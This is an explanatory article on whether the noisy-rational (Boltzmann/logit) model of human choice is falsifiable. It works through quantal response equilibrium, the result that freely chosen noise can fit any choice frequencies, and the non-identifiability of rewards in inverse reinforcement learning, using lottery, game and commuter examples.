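# Is the noisy-rational model of human choice falsifiable, and which restrictions make it testable?

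## The noisy-rational model and what it takes to test it

The noisy-rational model is a family of mathematical models of human choice in which people pick better options more often than worse ones, but not every time. Psychologists built the first versions to describe how people compare lights and sounds. Economists adapted them to forecast travel and to explain play in laboratory games, and computer scientists now use them to infer people's preferences from their behavior. The model often fits the data well, but a good fit supports it only if there are possible data that it could not have fitted.

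A researcher repeatedly offers a person a choice between two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads, so it is worth $5 on average. Ticket B pays $4 for certain. The person chooses B 30% of the time, which could have any of three explanations. If average winnings are the right measure of value, the person makes a mistake three times in ten. But the person may like certainty, which the researcher's values for the tickets leave out. Or the person may misjudge the coin and think that heads comes up only 45% of the time.

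### The Boltzmann model

The best-known noisy-rational model, which economists call logit and computer scientists call softmax, is the Boltzmann model. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to an exponential function of the option's value:

P(A) = exp(β·v(A)) / [exp(β·v(A)) + exp(β·v(B)) + …]

Here v(A) is the value of option A, and the sum at the bottom runs over every option on the menu. The number β (beta) is the rationality parameter, which sets how strongly values steer choices. With two options the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(v(A) − v(B)))), so only the gap between the two values matters. For the tickets, with value in dollars, three settings of β give these results:

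| β (per dollar) | Chance of taking B when A is worth $1 more | Chance of taking B when A is worth $3 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.85 | 30% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.7% | less than 0.0001% |

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at β = 5 mistakes almost disappear. The observed 30% implies a β of about 0.85 if the gap is one dollar. If the person values certainty at an extra 50 cents, the gap shrinks to 50 cents and the same 30% implies a β of about 1.7. A person who thinks that heads comes up 45% of the time also sees a gap of 50 cents. One choice frequency determines only the product of β and the value gap, so all of these accounts match it exactly.

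### Where the formula comes from

The standard derivation assumes a person who makes no mistakes and always takes the option with the highest utility. The utility of each option is its value v plus a random term that the researcher cannot see. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) outlines the argument. Let the random terms be independent draws from a Gumbel (or extreme-value) distribution, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−βx)). Suppose the draw for A is x. Then A beats B if the draw for B is below x + v(A) − v(B), and the Gumbel formula gives the probability of that. If A has more rivals, the probabilities that it beats each one can be multiplied together, because the draws are independent.

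The last step is to average over all possible values of x. Substituting t = exp(−βx) turns this average into the integral of exp(−tS) over positive t, where S is the sum of exp(β·(v(j) − v(A))) over all options j. The integral equals 1/S, which is the Boltzmann formula. A larger β means less noise, because the standard deviation of each random term is about 1.28/β, or $1.50 for the person with the tickets.

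There is no psychological reason to prefer the Gumbel distribution. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the assumption restrictive and say it appeals because it saves computation, since normally distributed terms yield no such closed formula.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the same formula in a different way. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, which means they settle for something good enough instead of finding the best. They assume that the person's average reward falls short of the best available reward by an amount ε. Many patterns of choice have that average, so they select the one with maximum entropy, which spreads choices as evenly as the constraint allows, on the principle that a modeller should add no information beyond the constraint. The result is the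 Boltzmann model, with β determined by ε. β is infinite when the shortfall is zero, zero when the shortfall equals that of random choice, and negative when the shortfall is larger still.

The person with the tickets gives up a dollar 30% of the time, so ε is 30 cents and β is again 0.85. With two options, the entropy principle adds nothing, because only one split of choices between A and B loses 30 cents on average. It starts to matter with three options, but it is a rule for modellers, and real people need not follow it.

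These derivations assume quite different things about the person. In the Gumbel version, the randomness reflects what the researcher doesn't know, while a satisficer does choose badly some of the time. Rawat and Rust mention a third account, due to Matějka and McKay, in which learning about the options takes effort and the Boltzmann form follows if people allocate that effort optimally. All three lead to the same formula, so we can't tell which is right from choice frequencies that agree with it.

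### From lights and sounds to games

The idea of random choice came from experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was more intense. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) recount in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that people's answers tracked the difference in intensity but became erratic when the difference was small. Louis Thurstone modelled such judgements in 1927. In 1959 Duncan Luce started from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not change when further options join the menu. The University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) derives the logit formula from this axiom and the requirement that every option has some chance of being chosen. These psychologists treated choice itself as random. The economist Daniel McFadden, whose key paper appeared in 1974, instead treated each person as a consistent maximiser and attributed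 the randomness to tastes and circumstances that the analyst can't observe.

McFadden also tested the model publicly early on. In Access Magazine, McFadden recalled using it to forecast ridership on BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, before the trains ran. The model predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden said the team had been right partly "for the wrong reasons". The model had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus, and these errors apparently offset each other.

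McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied noisy choice to games, where the value of an action depends on what the other players do, and they are noisy too. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of choice probabilities at which each player responds noisily to expected payoffs and correctly expects how often the others choose each action. Let p be the choice probabilities of all the players, u(p) the resulting expected payoffs, and σ the rule that turns expected payoffs into choice probabilities. Then p is a QRE if p = σ(u(p)). When σ is the Boltzmann formula and the noise goes to zero, QRE approaches Nash equilibrium, in which every player's action is a best response to the others.

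Goeree and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose between two locations, one of which gets crowded. The first location pays 5/3 minus the probability that the other player goes there, and the second always pays 0.5. Players follow Luce's ratio rule, which is related to the Boltzmann formula but simpler. Under this rule, the probability of an action is its payoff divided by the sum of the payoffs. If each player expects the other to go to the first location two-thirds of the time, that location pays 1. Each player then goes there with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), which is two-thirds, as the other expects. A decision by one person is a game with one player, so results about QRE also apply to the lottery tickets.

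### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher knows the payoffs because they set them. In reward learning, a computer scientist observes what people do and tries to infer the reward, a numerical measure of what they were after, so that a machine can pursue it. This inference requires an assumption about how reward leads to behaviour, usually the Boltzmann model.

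One source of evidence is demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning takes records of someone performing a task, such as driving across a city, and looks for a reward function that accounts for them. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from all the trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that the person could have produced, with probability proportional to exp(β times the total reward). Rawat and Rust's survey covers several methods that build on this idea:

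- Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts from a prior probability for each candidate reward function. It uses the Boltzmann formula to compute how likely the observed actions are under each candidate, and updates the probabilities accordingly.
- Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, from Ziebart and colleagues in 2010, looks at features of the behaviour such as distance travelled. Among all policies (rules for choosing actions) that match the expert's average features, it picks the most random one. The answer again has the Boltzmann form, and Rawat and Rust show that the method is nearly identical to an economist's model with Gumbel noise.

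Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 Google Maps project that used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%.

The other main source is pairwise comparisons, in which a person looks at, for example, two robot trajectories and says which is better. For two options, the Boltzmann formula is called the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model is a function, often a neural network, that researchers fit to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If 70% of people prefer the first trajectory to the second, the fitted rewards will differ by 0.85/β. Only the product of β and the reward gap affects the probabilities, so researchers can set β to 1 without loss of generality.

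Jeon and colleagues treat less obvious signals the same way, such as switching a robot off, which counts as choosing a stationary robot over whatever it was about to do. They also warn that if the robot's model of the human is wrong, the robot could learn a worse reward from people than a designer would have written by hand. Fitting a reward model doesn't by itself check for this, because the procedure assumes the Boltzmann formula and adjusts the reward to fit whatever choices people make.

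### Falsifiable and identified

A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2010) repeats Karl Popper's example of swans. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans refutes "there is a non-white swan". Many theories make claims of both sorts, including the theory that people maximise utility. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x contradicts that theory, but we can never tell from choices between pairs whether a numerical utility lies behind consistent preferences.

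The empirical content of a model is the set of possible observations that it rules out. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Revealed Preference and Model Theory*, describe it as the set of all a theory's falsifiable predictions. A model is saturated if it has enough free parameters to match every possible frequency exactly. Such a model rules out nothing, so it fits perfectly whatever the data are.

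Identification instead concerns the parameters. A parameter is identified if unlimited data would determine its value. Rawat and Rust ask whether we can work backwards from a person's behaviour to a single combination of the rewards, beliefs and patience that produced it. Without further restrictions, more than one combination could produce the same behaviour.

In general, neither property implies the other, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) point out in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, although too many free parameters can destroy both. Small examples confirm this. In the ticket example, if the dollar gap is beyond dispute, β is the only unknown, and the observed 30% identifies it as 0.85. But any other frequency strictly between 0% and 100% would have identified some other β, so nothing the person did could have counted against the model. If β cannot be negative,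 the only thing the model rules out is choosing B more than half the time.

The reverse case needs three prizes whose rewards are unknown. Suppose that people choose the first over the second 70% of the time, and the second over the third 70% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, we multiply the two odds of 7 to 3 to get 49 to 9, so people must choose the first over the third about 84% of the time. If the real figure is 70%, the model is false. The rewards remain unidentified, because the predictions stay the same if we double every reward and halve β, or if we add the same amount to every reward.

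Bamber and van Santen's *How to assess a model's testability and identifiability* (2000) supplies rules of thumb for such cases. Under the simplest, a model is testable if it has fewer parameters than there are observable quantities. This rule would give the wrong answer for the three prizes, where there are four parameters (three rewards and β) and only three frequencies. Bamber and van Santen therefore reserve it for identifiable models. For other models, they count the independent directions in which the predictions can move as the parameters vary, which is the maximum rank of the matrix of partial derivatives. For the three prizes that number is two, because the predictions depend only on the two reward gaps, each multiplied by β. The model is testable because two is less than the number of frequencies, and it isn't identified because two is also less than the number of parameters. Bamber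 and van Santen treat the results of these rules as presumptive, pending a fuller analysis.

### Content depends on the data

Whether a model has content also depends on what one can observe. Chambers and colleagues' definitions require one to list the possible observations before asking what a theory forbids. For noisy choice, four kinds of data matter most.

Repeating a single decision does little to test the model. A million more offers of the same two tickets would turn 30% into 30.02%, but would not provide a second number to compare it with. Haile and colleagues similarly point out that the fit in a single game is uninformative, however often people play it, unless one restricts the noise heavily in advance.

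Data on many payoffs are more useful. If the researcher raises the prize on ticket A to $14, the gap grows to $3, and a person whose β stays at 0.85 should take B 7% of the time.

Using many menus allows another kind of check. Suppose the researcher adds a ticket C, which also pays $4 for certain. Under the Boltzmann formula, the odds between A and B must stay at 7 to 3 and C must be chosen as often as B, so the shares should be about 54% for A and 23% each for B and C.

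Finally, the researcher might observe the same person in many environments, where the person's goals stay the same but the consequences of actions change, as when a bridge closes on a commuter's usual route. Rawat and Rust explain that rewards that imply identical behaviour in one environment can imply different behaviour in another. They cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments identifies the reward up to a constant.

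Each of these predictions assumes that something stays the same from one observation to the next. If β can change when the prize changes, the model no longer predicts the 7%, and a researcher who fits a new β to every set of payoffs can't test the model this way.

A full account of noisy choice has three components that a researcher can fix or leave free. The first is the noise distribution, which need not be Gumbel. The random terms may also be larger for some options than for others, or correlated across options. The second is the reward, which may be a payoff set by the experimenter or an unknown to infer. The third is the planning procedure that turns rewards into actions, including what the person believes and how far ahead they look. Even methods that share the Boltzmann formula differ in their planning procedure. According to Rawat and Rust, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning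 values each action as if the person would act perfectly from the next step on, whereas the maximum causal entropy method accounts for randomness in the person's later actions.

Leaving even one component free can let the model fit any behaviour. Haile and colleagues proved that QRE can match any behaviour in a single game when payoffs are known but the noise distribution is free. When the noise is known but the reward is free, Rawat and Rust note that using the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities as the reward always fits the behaviour perfectly. Free beliefs can likewise make the model fit the lottery-ticket choices. If payoffs are fixed in dollars and β is 5, a level at which mistakes should be rare, the model still predicts that a person who thinks heads comes up 41.7% of the time will take ticket B on 30% of occasions.

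## When payoffs are known but the noise is free

When the experimenter sets the payoffs, the main remaining choice is the noise distribution. According to Haile and colleagues, researchers applying quantal response equilibrium (QRE) to experiments usually assumed the Boltzmann form, estimated β from the data and compared the predicted choice frequencies with the observed ones. They rarely ran formal tests, but the match often looked very good. One team found that QRE fit best in the centipede game, where two players take turns deciding whether to stop or let the stakes grow, and wrote that the facts "lend strong support" to the model.

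Part of this success is automatic, because Nash equilibrium is the limiting case of QRE with no noise. A researcher who picks the best-fitting amount of noise therefore can't get a worse fit than Nash equilibrium gives. QRE often fit much better, though, and Haile and colleagues asked how much evidence that was for the model.

### Any frequencies can be an equilibrium

Haile and colleagues studied games with finitely many players and actions, in which everyone chooses without seeing what the others do. They proved that any choice frequencies are a QRE under some noise distribution, as long as every action has some chance of being played. This is true even if every player picks their worst action 99% of the time.

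The noise must average zero for every action, so it can't simply be a hidden bonus for one of them. The theorem also survives either of two stronger restrictions:

- The random terms for a player's different actions are independent of each other, but may have different distributions.
- The random terms all have the same distribution, but may depend on each other.

The theorem does not cover noise that is both independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), such as the Gumbel noise behind the Boltzmann formula.

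The theorem also applies to one-person decisions, including the lottery-ticket example. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives one-person examples in which the probability of choosing the worse of two options can be arbitrarily close to 1.

### Matching the data with independent noise

Suppose the person with the tickets takes B 90% of the time, although B is worth $1 less than A. To explain this, let B's random term be +$1.50 with probability 0.9 and −$13.50 with probability 0.1. Let A's random term be +$0.25 or −$0.25 with equal probability, independently of B's. Both terms average zero. For B, the gains contribute 0.9 × $1.50 = $1.35, which cancels the losses' 0.1 × $13.50 = $1.35.

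The person takes B whenever B's random term exceeds A's by more than $1. If B's term is +$1.50, it exceeds A's by at least $1.25, so the person takes B. If it is −$13.50, the person takes A. The person therefore takes B exactly 90% of the time, and always takes the ticket that seems better at that moment.

The same recipe works for any other frequency p. B's random term is +$1.50 with probability p, and the loss that brings the average back to zero is 1.50 × p/(1 − p):

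| Share of choices going to B | B's random term when high | B's random term when low |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$1.50 | −$0.17 |
| 30% | +$1.50 | −$0.64 |
| 50% | +$1.50 | −$1.50 |
| 90% | +$1.50 | −$13.50 |
| 99% | +$1.50 | −$148.50 |

This works because the zero-average rule limits how much the noise favours B on average, while choices depend on how often the noise favours B by enough to make it the choice. The noise can give B a modest bonus nine times in ten and still average zero if it gives B a huge penalty the tenth time. Goeree and colleagues point out that matching any frequency would be trivial without the rule, and the example shows that the rule makes it only slightly harder.

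The definition of QRE requires noise that varies continuously, but these random terms take only two values each. We can fix this by spreading each value evenly over a range of 10 cents on either side. B's high values then start at $1.40, still more than a dollar above A's maximum of $0.35, and the frequency stays at exactly 90%. Haile and colleagues use narrow bell curves for the same purpose.

With more than two actions, they put the actions in an arbitrary order and make the noise larger for actions earlier in the order. The first action either beats all the others or loses to all of them, whatever their random terms are. If it loses, the second action either beats or loses to everything that remains, and so on. Here is an example with three actions, where the worst is chosen most often:

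| Action | Payoff | High random term | Low random term | Resulting frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | +3 (probability 0.5) | −3 (probability 0.5) | 50% |
| Y | 1 | +1.5 (probability 0.6) | −2.25 (probability 0.4) | 30% |
| Z | 2 | +0.25 (probability 0.5) | −0.25 (probability 0.5) | 20% |

X is worth 3 when its noise term is high, which is more than Y or Z can ever be worth, so it wins. When the term is low, as it is half the time, X is worth −3 and always loses. Y then wins if its own noise term is high, which happens 60% of the time, so Y wins in 30% of all cases and Z in the remaining 20%.

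### Matching the data with identical noise

We can also match the 90% with random terms that have the same distribution for both tickets. This answers the possible objection that nobody's noise has enormous swings for one ticket and tiny ones for the other.

The random terms for A and B can be drawn from a circle with a circumference of 20, marked with the numbers from −10 to 10 so that a point moving past 10 reappears at −10. A's term is the number at a point chosen at random on the circle, and B's term is the number 2 units forward from that point. Each term is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, so the two have the same distribution and both average zero.

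They are tightly linked, however. B's term is 2 higher than A's unless the move crosses the point where the numbering restarts. This happens 10% of the time, when A's term is above 8, and B's term is then 18 lower. The person takes B only if B's term is more than 1 higher, so they take B 90% of the time. The larger the circle, the closer this share is to 100%.

Here each ticket's noise looks fair on its own, and the bias comes from how the two terms move together. A stricter symmetry condition, exchangeability, would exclude this case because it requires the joint distribution to stay the same when we swap the actions' labels. The circle example fails this condition because B's term is usually higher than A's, and swapping the labels would reverse that.

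### Why equilibrium doesn't help

In a game, each player responds to what the others do, so their choices have to fit together. A real game shows why this requirement doesn't narrow the possibilities much, though Haile and colleagues acknowledge that one might expect it to.

*Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) reanalyses an experiment by Jack Ochs that McKelvey and Palfrey used in their original paper on QRE. Two players, Row and Column, each choose between a first and a second action. Row earns 1.11 cents if both choose their first action and 0.28 cents if both choose their second. Column earns 1.11 cents if their choices differ. All other payoffs are zero, and the amounts are in 1982 US cents.

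In the first 16 periods, Row took its first action 52.7% of the time and Column took its first action 36.6% of the time. Given Column's behaviour, Row's first action was worth 0.41 cents on average and its second 0.18 cents. Given Row's behaviour, Column's first action was worth 0.53 cents on average and its second 0.59 cents.

Suppose Row had taken the first action only 10% of the time, while Column's behaviour stayed the same. Row's expected payoffs would still be 0.41 and 0.18 cents, because they depend only on Column's choices. We already know how to build noise that makes someone choose the worse of two actions 90% of the time. Column's expected payoffs would change to 1.00 and 0.11 cents, and we can build separate noise that makes Column choose the first action 36.6% of the time at those payoffs. Each player then responds to what the other does, so the result is a QRE.

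The equilibrium requirement affects a player only through expected payoffs. Once we observe how often everyone chooses each action, those payoffs are fixed numbers, and the game splits into separate one-person problems. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, Friedman and Mauersberger (2022) therefore call QRE "completely vacuous" if any rule for turning payoffs into choice probabilities is allowed.

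The theorem covers how often each player chooses each action, but doesn't cover correlations between players' choices. On the usual interpretation, each player's noise is private and independent of everyone else's, so their choices should be independent too, which Haile and colleagues suggest checking. A correlation would count against the assumption that noise is independent across players, but finding none wouldn't show that people tend to choose better options.

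### What i.i.d. noise rules out

Requiring the noise to be independent and identically distributed makes the model testable again. Under this restriction, B's random term is as likely to exceed A's by more than $1 as A's is to exceed B's by more than $1. The two events can't happen together, so neither can have a probability above one half. The person can therefore take the worse ticket at most half the time, and taking it 90% of the time would refute the model.

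In their 2018 primer, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey call the charge that QRE lacks empirical content "irrelevant", because virtually all applications assume i.i.d. noise. They show that with two options, such noise makes each equally likely to be chosen when payoffs are equal, and favours the better option when they differ. But this is a weak prediction for a person choosing alone between two options, because any frequency from 0% to 50% for the worse option is compatible with some i.i.d. noise.

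The prediction is stronger with three actions because the frequencies must follow the same order as the payoffs. Three unequal frequencies can come in six orders, so the prediction rules out at least five-sixths of the possible combinations.

If all players in a game have the same noise distribution, their choices can also be compared with one another. Friedman and Mauersberger show that when everyone has two actions, a player with more at stake, measured by the difference in expected payoff between the two actions, must choose the better action more often than a player with less at stake. In two-player games, this condition alone excludes at least three-eighths of the possible pairs of frequencies.

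The first 16 periods of Ochs's game fail this test. Column chose the better action 63.4% of the time with only 0.06 cents at stake, while Row did so 52.7% of the time with 0.23 cents at stake. Each player's behaviour alone is compatible with i.i.d. noise, but the two players can't share a noise distribution if they cared only about the payoffs in cents.

### What the logit form adds

The logit, or Boltzmann, form goes further by fixing the shape of the noise and leaving only β free. Suppose a person choosing alone has three options worth 0, 1 and 2. The model requires the choice frequencies to be in the ratio 1 : x : x², where x = exp(β). If the person chooses the best option 51% of the time, they must choose the middle one about 31% of the time and the worst about 18%. A split of 51%, 26% and 23% would contradict the model, even though better options are still chosen more often.

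As β varies, the predicted frequencies trace a curve through the space of all possible combinations. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that this is generally true of logit QRE, although some games have several curves. In a two-player game with three actions each, four frequencies can vary freely, two for each player, so a curve takes up almost none of the space.

In Ochs's game there are only two such frequencies, and Turocy plots the curve inside a square. With β at zero, both players choose their first action half the time. As β grows, Row's frequency rises to about 62% and then falls back to 50%, while Column's falls to 20%. These last two values are the Nash equilibrium. Turocy looked for the point on the curve that best fits each stretch of the experiment:

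| Periods | Observed first-action shares (Row, Column) | Best-fitting β | Fitted shares (Row, Column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7%, 36.6% | 1.85 | 61.6%, 38.3% |
| 17–32 | 57.3%, 39.3% | 1.57 | 61.0%, 40.5% |
| 33–48 | 61.0%, 30.2% | 3.31 | 61.4%, 30.1% |
| 49–52 | 45.5%, 28.5% | effectively infinite | 50.0%, 20.0% |

The model fits periods 33–48 almost perfectly, and this fit is informative because most possible pairs of frequencies lie well away from the model's curve. In the first 16 periods, its prediction of Row's behaviour is off by nine percentage points.

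The model fits the last four periods worse. Row chose the second action more than half the time, which made Column's first action the better one, yet Column chose the second action 71.5% of the time. Row also favoured the worse action. No i.i.d. noise can produce such frequencies, although four periods are few and Column's payoffs differed by only a tenth of a cent. Turocy also estimated β by taking the observed expected payoffs as given and finding the value that best explains the choices. For these periods that method gives a β of zero, which means random choice, whereas the standard method gives perfect rationality. When the data are far from the curve, an estimate of β may depend more on the method than on how the players behaved.

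Researchers can also loosen the logit form by letting Row and Column have different values of β. We can then match the first 16 periods exactly, with a β of about 0.47 for Row and 9.1 for Column. Two parameters can match any two frequencies, provided each player favours the better action. Haile and colleagues report that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber made this change in 2000, after logit QRE with a shared β had failed to fit similar games.

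### A game in which logit rules out little

Even a shared β doesn't guarantee a demanding test. Haile and colleagues illustrate this with a game from McKelvey and Palfrey's paper, in which one player chooses A1, A2 or A3 and the other chooses B1, B2 or B3. The table shows the first player's payoffs, and the second player loses whatever the first one gains:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 15 | 0 | −2 |
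| **A2** | 0 | −15 | −1 |
| **A3** | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the players choose A3 and B3. A single β has to fit four free frequencies, which looks like a hard test.

But A2 is a bad choice if there is any real chance of B2, because the first player could lose 15. B1 is just as risky for the second player. McKelvey and Palfrey calculate that once β passes a certain threshold, logit players almost never choose A2 or B1. Many other theories would also predict this. The game is symmetric once we relabel the actions, so we only still need to explain how often the first player chooses A1 rather than A3.

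If the second player never chooses B1, A3 is worth exactly 2 more than A1, whatever the mix of B2 and B3. The odds of A3 against A1 are then exp(2β), which can take any value above 1 as β varies. Logit therefore implies only that people choose A3 at least as often as A1, and exchangeable noise of any shape implies that too. So if players do avoid A2 and B1, a close logit fit is no evidence for the logit form itself.

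Haile and colleagues recommend working out the full range of frequencies that a model allows in a particular game before interpreting its fit. In Ochs's game, that range is a thin curve, but in the game with A1, A2 and A3, the model can hardly fail if players avoid the two dangerous actions.

### Choices that reveal nothing about payoffs

The theorem also implies that when the payoffs are unknown, we can't infer anything about them from the choice frequencies, because any payoffs are compatible with any frequencies. Suppose we see someone choose B over A 90% of the time and don't know what either is worth to them. B could be worth $1 less than A, as in the earlier example, or $100 less, if we multiply all the random terms by 100. B could also be worth more than A.

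Haile and colleagues stress that this is worse than an ordinary failure of identification, where the data often narrow down a parameter without determining it exactly. A single set of choice frequencies doesn't narrow down the payoffs at all, even if we assume that the noise is independent or that its distributions are identical. An analyst who thinks that lopsided noise is unlikely would still conclude that B is probably better, but this conclusion depends on beliefs about noise that the choices can't confirm.

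The problem hardly affects laboratory research on QRE, where the experimenter can calculate expected payoffs from the rules of the game and the observed choices. Economists who estimate preferences from market data usually observe how choices change when prices or the available options change, and they make assumptions about how the noise behaves when that happens. The problem does matter for anyone trying to infer a person's rewards from repeated choices in one situation. For any given β, the Boltzmann model converts a 90% choice frequency into a definite reward gap, but only because it assumes a particular noise distribution.

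### What the critics concluded

Haile and colleagues object to judging QRE by its fit in a single game, and they say explicitly that their result is not a critique of QRE itself. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey accepted in 2005 that QRE can fit any choice frequencies if the noise is arbitrary, but replied that economically sensible assumptions about the noise make it testable.

So both sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about how much to trust the assumption of i.i.d. noise. Goeree and colleagues defend it as standard practice in QRE research and in applied work on individual choice. Haile and colleagues question it because larger payoffs may come with larger errors, and similar actions may have similar errors. For example, someone who misjudges the value of one bus route will probably misjudge a parallel route in the same way.

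These doubts also make failures harder to interpret. A bad fit counts against QRE only as far as we trust the assumptions about noise and payoffs, because a defender can always blame either one. In a 2003 study cited by Haile and colleagues, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected QRE with i.i.d. noise in a matching pennies game similar to Ochs's. They then fitted the data by adding a parameter for risk aversion, which changes what the money is worth to the players.

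## When the noise is known but the reward is free

Adding risk aversion to the matching pennies game meant estimating how much the players valued the money. In reward learning, the researcher fixes the noise in advance, usually as the Gumbel noise that gives the Boltzmann formula, and infers the whole reward function from behaviour.

### A single menu

With options worth 0, 1 and 2, a split of 51%, 26% and 23% contradicted the Boltzmann model. If nobody knows what the options are worth, the same split causes no trouble. We can turn the Boltzmann formula around and read the rewards off the frequencies:

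v(A) − v(B) = (1/β)·log(P(A)/P(B))

The most popular option must be worth 0.67/β more than the middle one, which must be worth 0.12/β more than the least popular. The model would also fit any other split of choices perfectly, with different reward gaps.

This doesn't depend on the Gumbel distribution. If someone takes ticket B 90% of the time, Gumbel noise fits that rate exactly when B's reward is 1.21 standard deviations higher than A's, and normal noise fits it exactly when the gap is 1.28. These are standard deviations of the difference between the two random terms.

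The economist Steven Berry proved a general result of this kind in 1994 for models of consumer demand. If the noise has a fixed, continuous distribution under which any option could be chosen, whatever the options' average utilities, then for any positive choice probabilities there is a set of average utilities that produces them. This set is unique once we set one option's average utility to zero.

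To see why a match always exists, we fix one option's utility at zero and start the others so low that people would almost never choose them. We then raise each of these in turn until its predicted share reaches its observed share. Each increase takes some share from the other options, so we repeat the process, and the utilities only ever rise. No raised option ever exceeds its observed share, so the option at zero always keeps at least its observed share. It would lose that share if another option's utility grew without limit, so the utilities must converge, and they converge to values that match every share.

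With n options, the model has n − 1 reward gaps to fit n − 1 freely varying choice frequencies, so it is saturated. It still rules out a choice probability of exactly zero, but no finite record can show that a person would never choose an option. The reward gaps are identified, unlike when the noise was free.

### Choices with consequences

Inverse reinforcement learning mostly deals with choices that affect later choices. This might make the model testable, because a person's actions in many situations must all serve the same long-run goal.

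A person wakes up each day either in town or at a lake cabin, and decides whether to stay or take the bus to the other place. Waking up at the cabin gives a reward 1 higher than waking up in town, and taking the bus lowers the reward by 1. This is a small Markov decision process, which consists of states (town and cabin), actions (stay and travel), a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state, transition probabilities T(s′|s, a) for where each action leads, and a discount factor γ. With γ at 0.9, a reward tomorrow counts for 90% of the same reward today.

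A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. If the person chooses noisily and expects to keep doing so, the policy follows from the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β)·log Σ exp(β·Q(s, a))

π(a|s) = exp(β·(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Q(s, a) is the value of an action, including its consequences, and the sum in the first line runs over the possible next states. V(s) is the value of being in a state, and the sum in the second line runs over the actions available there. The third line is the Boltzmann formula.

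Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives these equations from Gumbel noise that averages zero, which makes V(s) the expected value of whichever action comes out best. The same equations also follow if the person receives a bonus for being unpredictable, equal to 1/β times the entropy of their choices. As with a single choice, we can't tell from behaviour which account is right.

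With β at 1, the cabin is worth 1.58 more than town to the traveller. Taking the bus from town loses 1 but gains 0.9 × 1.58 = 1.42, a net advantage of 0.42 over staying, so the traveller leaves town on 60.4% of mornings. From the cabin, the bus has a net disadvantage of 2.42, and the traveller leaves on only 8.1% of mornings.

### The log of the policy as a reward

Now suppose that we know only the two percentages. We can explain them, or any others strictly between 0% and 100%, by making the reward of each action the logarithm of its probability:

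r(s, a) = (1/β)·log π(a|s)

To check this, suppose V is zero in every state. The first soft Bellman equation then makes Q equal to r. In the second, exp(β·Q(s, a)) equals π(a|s), and these probabilities add up to 1 over the actions in each state. The log of 1 is zero, so V is zero, as supposed. The third equation then gives the policy we started with.

This works with any number of states, any transition probabilities and any discount factor. It would explain the behavior of someone who travels back and forth every day with a few exceptions, or of someone who nearly always stays put. Long-run goals need not link the person's actions in different states, because the reward can be chosen so that every state is equally valuable. Looking ahead then makes no difference to the person's choices, and each state can be treated as a separate menu.

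Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that many methods in effect make the value constant across states, and describe this as a tacit assumption that the person is short-sighted.

### Rewards that fit equally well

The log-policy reward is only one of infinitely many that fit. Cao and colleagues prove that we can choose any number v(s) for each state and get another:

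r(s, a) = (1/β)·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·v(s′)

Under this reward, v(s) is the value of each state, and the policy stays the same. Only rewards of this form produce that policy for the given β. Counting parameters gives the same result. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, the reward function has |S||A| values, but the policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) independent choice probabilities, which leaves |S| numbers free.

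Computer scientists call the added terms potential shaping. When someone moves to a better state, the terms subtract that state's value from the reward, then add it back while the person is there. This changes when the rewards arrive without changing how plans compare.

The table shows three rewards for the traveller that all imply exactly 60.4% and 8.1% when the bus runs normally. It also shows what each implies during a strike, when the bus runs one morning in ten and a failed attempt leaves the traveller where they were.

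| Reward function | Stay in town | Leave town | Stay at cabin | Leave cabin | Strike: leaves town | Strike: leaves cabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin worth 1, bus costs 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 40.2% | 16.8% |
| Log-policy | −0.93 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −2.51 | 60.4% | 8.1% |
| Staying set to zero | 0 | 8 | 0 | −10 | 98.5% | 0.2% |

Under the log-policy reward, the person would not react to the strike, because they do not care where the bus takes them. Under the last reward, they would try to leave town almost every morning, because an attempt earns 8 even if it fails, and failing lets them try again the next day.

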